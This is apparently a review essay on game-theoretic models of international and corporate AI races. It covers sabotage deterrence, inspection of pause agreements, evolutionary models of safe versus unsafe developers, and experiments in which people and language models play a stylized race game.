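Suppose a successful US bid for superintelligence would leave the United States 10 better off and China 20 worse off. If China sabotages the bid, the risk of escalation leaves China 4 worse off, and the United States ends up 5 worse off than if it had never made the bid. China therefore gains by sabotaging a project it knows is a bid. The United States holds back if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above two-thirds, because at two-thirds its expected gain from bidding is 10 × 1/3 − 5 × 2/3 = 0.

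This result depends on the loss of 5. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. If the two losses are equal, the loss of 5 becomes zero, and a bid is worth making unless sabotage is certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still force a racing state to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and could push it towards less dangerous methods. That would slow the race, which is a weaker effect than deterring it.

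### The observability problem

A state can sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence only if it detects the bid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why a state might miss it. First, chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Third, development is spread across many laboratories, often with several sites each. Fourth, spying can itself cause a crisis, particularly since information that reveals a rival's progress can also help a state catch up.

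Arnold warns of both missed bids and false alarms. Extending the game above shows how false alarms weaken deterrence. Suppose Chinese intelligence raises an alarm for 80 percent of real bids and 20 percent of ordinary AI programmes, and the United States also loses 5 if an ordinary programme is sabotaged. If China acted on every alarm, a bid would be worth −2 to the United States and an ordinary programme −1, so the United States would not bid. But then every alarm would be false, and China would lose 4 each time it attacked a harmless programme. If China therefore ignored the alarms, the United States would bid.

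In equilibrium, both states randomise. The United States makes a bid about 6 percent of the time, and China acts on 91 percent of alarms. Sabotage occurs about 21 percent of the time, and four out of five attacks hit an ordinary programme. Inspections that cut the rate of false alarms from 20 to 2 percent would reduce sabotage to about 2 percent and bids to less than 1 percent. China could stop the bids entirely by committing to act on every alarm, but under the original error rates it would attack a fifth of all ordinary programmes.

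Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They consider frontier projects relatively easy to find and damage, because they need huge data centres that give off a lot of heat. They also say that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. In their view, red lines need not be precise, since American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons seem to deter such attacks without a published threshold. They add that fear of sabotage could give states a reason to accept inspections.

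The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, since states could sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommended it. But it gives less reason to think that sabotage would deter a rival. The threat can fail if the state making it can't tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary programme. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says deterrence requires a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Such a level may exist if large data centres remain necessary, but it may not if methods like DeepSeek's make small projects sufficient.

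### Root's games of sabotage

In MAIM, sabotage protects a state from a rival's breakthrough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a game in which sabotage benefits a state even before any breakthrough is near. The United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both choose sabotage.

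Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and finds that each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI to others. Those dangers could give both states a reason to support nonproliferation.

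The result on repeated play contrasts with the model of Abraham and colleagues, where the threat of future retaliation could hold back both countries. The following example, whose payoffs differ from Root's, shows how a wonder weapon can undermine that threat. In each round, each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. A state that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Both states value each round at 80 percent of the one before, so permanent cooperation is worth 15 to each.

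| What a lone saboteur can expect | Value of sabotaging first |
|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage in every later round | 12.0 |
| A 20 percent chance of a weapon that ends retaliation and brings 6 a round | 15.2 |
| The same weapon, with a 10 percent chance that the attempt ends in catastrophe | 14.1 |

In the first row, retaliation alone is enough to preserve cooperation. The weapon ends cooperation because the saboteur may never face retaliation, and the danger of a catastrophe restores it. This catastrophe happens only if someone breaks the peace, so it affects the decision, unlike the catastrophe in Tan's model, which cancels out.

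### Why an agreement may run out of time

Inspections could reduce false alarms and give states an alternative to sabotage, but inspectors also have to catch a violator while there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between two countries could last under this constraint. The motivating case is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 under inspection.

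Gan again uses a takeoff model in which capability rises from 0 to 1 as compute grows, and adds a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

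months. With δ at 13.2 percent and diffusion initially contributing 3.9 times as much as own research, T is 12 months, twice the six-month lead. Catching up takes longer than the lead suggests because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan's full calibration, in which research speeds up over time, also gives 12 months.

While both countries respect a pause, the capability gap between them stays the same. But compute keeps doubling every six months, which doubles the speed of research at a given capability every year. The later a follower secretly restarts, therefore, the less time it needs to catch up. An inspection that takes ten months to expose a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

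### How much inspection is enough

Gan combines this shrinking window with a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without an answer from its rival gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. Inspectors discover a secret advance at a rate of m per month. If they do so within the window of w months, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

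e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means that m × w has to be at least 0.383. Inspection costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m cannot exceed 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Discovery rate needed, per month | Payoff after inspection costs |
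|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 the countries would rather race than bear the burden of enough inspection. The agreement can last only until month 18.9, far short of the five years in Plan A. Even before then, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race.

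The required discovery rates are surprisingly low. At the start of the pause, inspectors could take 31 months on average to find a violation, and by month 18 they could take about 19. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that doubted its rival's rationality would probably want a stricter standard. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require a discovery rate of 0.19 per month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

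The date also moves a great deal with the inputs:

| Change from the baseline | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
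| Countries are level, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

At half the inspection cost, the planned end of the 36-month pause sets the limit, because it would by then arrive before a cheater could catch up. Matching the leader's safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which raises what both countries will pay to preserve it. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months and requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. An agreement between the United States and China therefore becomes harder to keep as the gap in chips between them narrows.

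### What Gan's model assumes

The research equations make the window shrink, but when it becomes too short depends on values Gan chose, including the four payoffs, the cost of inspection and a fixed 12-month window for detecting a violation by the leader. If the leader's window also shrinks, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement fails after month 12.4. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Gan infers 81 percent from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time.

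A race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in the game's payoffs, but an 80 percent chance in the takeoff model. When Gan uses the takeoff model's risks, a country that discovers a violation at the start would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, so the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

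The game also counts being overtaken, even temporarily, as a strategic loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the takeoff period first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to launch an attack or a sabotage campaign.

In the model, inspectors never make false accusations, both countries believe their findings, and inspection costs only money. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can expose a country to attack. This danger is especially clear for AI, since an inspector who learns where the chips are and how they are cooled also learns how to sabotage them.

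Finally, the window shrinks because the agreement stops research but lets compute grow. If the two countries also froze their stocks of chips, a violation in the second year would take as long as one in the first. Inspectors would then have to count chips as well as monitor their use, and both countries would give up the services additional chips could have provided.

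## How simulated learners, people and language models play AI races

In most race models, players calculate their best replies to each other. Real decision-makers may instead copy whatever has worked for others, or react to a rival's last move without looking further ahead. Researchers have studied how simulated developers that learn by copying, paid volunteers and language models play versions of one simple AI race.

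### Developers that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. A safe developer needs W steps to reach the goal and spends c on precautions at each step. An unsafe developer spends nothing on precautions and works s times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers that tie share it. Each step also brings in revenue b, which the pair divides in proportion to speed. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p, its private risk. At each step, it also has a probability f of being found out and losing that step's revenue.

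Every so often, a developer compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

where β measures how strongly payoffs guide copying. If β is 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73 percent. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. Strategies that earn more tend to spread, even if everyone ends up worse off as a result.

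In a short race, the prize matters far more than revenue or the cost of precautions. Han and colleagues count payoffs per step, so a developer that finishes s times as fast gets s times as much from the same prize. Suppose s is 1.5 and the prize is worth 1 per step at the safe speed. Two safe developers then get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer expects 1.5 × (1 − p) against a safe rival, which gets nothing, and 0.75 × (1 − p) against another unsafe developer.

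| Private risk | Payoff if both are safe | Payoff if both are unsafe | Safe developer in an evenly mixed population | Unsafe developer in an evenly mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Unsafe work spreads when it earns more than safe work in an evenly mixed population, which happens if p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent here. But developers are better off all being unsafe only if p is below 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, each developer gains by cutting corners, but they are all worse off when everyone does it, so enforcing safety would help them. Above 78 percent, safe work spreads without enforcement. Below 33 percent, enforcement would make developers worse off. For example, it would cut their payoff from 0.60 to 0.50 when p is 20 percent. These comparisons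 count only developers' payoffs, not harm to the public.

Once the risk exceeds 67 percent, the race becomes an assurance game, and copying also determines which equilibrium developers reach. A population that learns by copying usually ends up unsafe if the risk is between 67 and 78 percent, and safe if it is above 78 percent.

More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. If the safe rivals also share in a setback, the thresholds barely change in a short race, because those rivals have already lost the prize and have little else to lose. This model differs from those in which one player's unsafe work endangers everything the others have.

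### When safety rules block useful speed

In a long race, revenue along the way matters more than the final prize. With Han and colleagues' values of b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, two safe developers earn 1 each per step and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before allowing for risk. When a safe developer races an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4.

The model also includes a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then repeats the rival's previous move. Against an unsafe rival, a conditional developer is at a disadvantage for only one step, so in a long race it does much better than a developer that is always safe. If nobody ever detects unsafe work, the conditional strategy does better than the unsafe one in an evenly mixed population once the risk exceeds 25 percent. But developers would be better off if they were all unsafe at any risk below 50 percent, so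 between 25 and 50 percent a population can settle on more caution than is good for it.

Monitoring can have the same effect. At a private risk of 20 percent and with no monitoring, unsafe work spreads and each developer earns an average of 1.6 per step. If unsafe developers have a 50 percent chance of detection at each step, safe work takes over and each developer earns 1 per step. Monitoring then reduces the developers' income by more than a third, although the risk was low enough to be worth taking. A regulator therefore has to know how long the race will last and how dangerous unsafe work is, and neither is easy to estimate for a new technology.

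Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) find in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that punishing unsafe developers can slow them down but can also suppress useful innovation. Rewarding safe developers can sometimes speed up development while keeping it safe.

Voluntary pledges might let a regulator avoid estimating the risk. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can agree before racing to be safe, and only those that break the agreement are punished. When the risk is low, developers that refuse to sign become more common, because nobody punishes them for going fast. When the risk is higher, the successful strategy is to sign, be safe with other signatories, punish those that cheat, and go fast against anyone who refused to sign, so that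 refusing gives no speed advantage. The punishment must be effective, because developers that sign and then cheat survive if punishing them hurts the punisher as much as it hurts them.

### Some developers have more rivals than others

In the models so far, any developer could meet and copy any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place developers on a network. Each developer races all its neighbours, adds up the payoffs and can copy only those neighbours. The results change little on a grid where everyone has four neighbours. But when most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many, unsafe work becomes much less common in short races. The range in which developers need a rule shrinks but doesn't disappear.

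A likely reason is that neighbours copy a hub's behaviour, which then affects the hub's own payoff. In the short race above, with a private risk of 50 percent, an unsafe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 20 × 0.75 = 15. When its neighbours see this and copy it, its payoff falls to 7.5. If the hub is safe and its neighbours copy it, it earns 10. Safe hubs therefore do better in the long run, and the rest of the network follows them. The effect disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, so that hubs no longer earn more just by being in more races.

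Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race, a small minority of these developers can shift the whole population towards safety. In a long race, making only the largest hub safe, 0.1 percent of the population, is enough to do this in most runs. This shift is a drawback when the risk is low and speed would benefit everyone.

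The few leading AI companies mostly compete directly with one another, which is closer to the original model than to a network of a thousand developers. The network results seem more relevant to the many smaller firms that follow the leaders' practices. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes evolutionary models of AI more broadly for mostly assuming a winner-takes-all race, when real development also includes cooperation such as shared safety tests.

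### What people did

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

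The round payoffs were the same as in the long race above: 1 each if both players were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and 2.4 against 0.6 if they differed. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

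In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player facing a rival that is always safe has a strong incentive to play one unsafe round. Doing so wins the race by half a step and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99, despite a 10 percent chance of a setback. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a player can do better by losing on purpose. Matching that rival leads to a tie and an expected payoff of 6.8, while a player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind, avoids any setback and gets 16.6.

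Fernández Domingos and Han compared people's choices with an evolutionary model of four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that repeat the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The predictions below assume that simulated players strongly favor copying strategies with higher payoffs. The participants' rates exclude the first round.

| Maximum risk | Payoff if both are always safe | Payoff if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, people |
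|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

People responded to the maximum risk much less than the model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, but they did not. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice among six gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. The evolutionary model fits better with β at 0.01, but much of the improvement comes from giving payoffs very little influence. At that value, a player copies someone who earns 20 units more only 55 percent of the time.

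The higher rate of unsafe play at 10 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. The odds of an unsafe choice were then about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and may not be purely causal, since each player's choices also depend on everything that happened earlier. An experiment that assigned the rival's moves at random could separate the effect of those moves from the effect of earlier play.

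The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In a simple regression, players who are ahead are slightly more likely to be unsafe. The expected effect appears only when the regression lets the influence of position depend on the players' choices in the previous round. If both players were safe in that round, each step behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another, and the effect reverses if the player was unsafe and the rival was safe. The effect is hard to measure partly because unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to be unsafe.

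### What language models did

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the same game against copies of themselves. The first column of results covers the first five rounds at all three risk levels. The other columns cover whole races, except that the human rates again exclude the first round.

| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
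|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | nearly all | – | almost none |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| People | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

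The players differed in ways that the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 switched almost completely from unsafe to safe moves as the risk rose, much as the evolutionary model predicts, while GPT-5-nano played mostly safe at every level of risk. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while both Claude models kept almost entirely to two. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

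The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 chose next. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the risk level for two of the Gemini models.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using only the two OpenAI models.

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

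Unsafe play does not rise steadily with the number of players, although the theory of Han and colleagues predicts that more competition encourages it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of competition, because the players divide a fixed revenue of 4 per round, so each added player also reduces what the others earn by being safe. If all are safe, each earns 0.33 with three players, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five.

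GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's head as a keen risk-taker, it made unsafe choices 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Again, this is probably because frequent unsafe play had put those leaders in front.

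Changing these instructions from the most cautious description of the company to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. The level of unsafe play therefore depends heavily on how the researcher describes the company and is not a fixed trait of the language model.

Some language models may not follow the game well enough to play it strategically. In a test of this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. It never chose unsafe development when the game was about technology companies, but it did in up to a third of rounds when the same game was presented with a different story. These results are a good reason to check a model's comprehension first, but they are little evidence about a much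 stronger model such as Claude Opus 5.

### From the game to firms and states

Players in these games could avoid any setback by coming second, but coming second would not protect a company from a catastrophe caused by a rival's AI. Participants also bore all the losses from their own unsafe choices, which should have made them more careful than a developer that shifts most of the danger onto others. But they could lose only a few pounds at most, which makes a gamble easy to accept. Because these last two differences affect risk-taking in opposite ways, the 56 percent rate of unsafe play cannot serve even as a rough estimate for real developers.

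The players also knew the prize, the risk and the exact state of the race. Developers have to guess all three, and their guesses may be self-serving. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to each other. Even though they knew the risk, players reacted more to their rival's last move than to a change in the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent. If company leaders behave similarly, visible restraint by one company might slow another more than a new estimate of the danger would. But companies decide through boards, investors and staff, and nobody has tested whether they react as individuals do.

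Role-playing exercises come closer to those conditions but give up experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act as governments and AI companies. Players tried to accumulate computing power, data and researchers. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally, and cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it. In some games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. These findings are based on the recollections of three facilitators, and the game was partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so its design may have encouraged such outcomes.

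Using language models to stand in for governments would be cheaper, but an earlier comparison suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily a more accurate substitute for human decision-makers. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The overall pattern of responses was similar. But of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.
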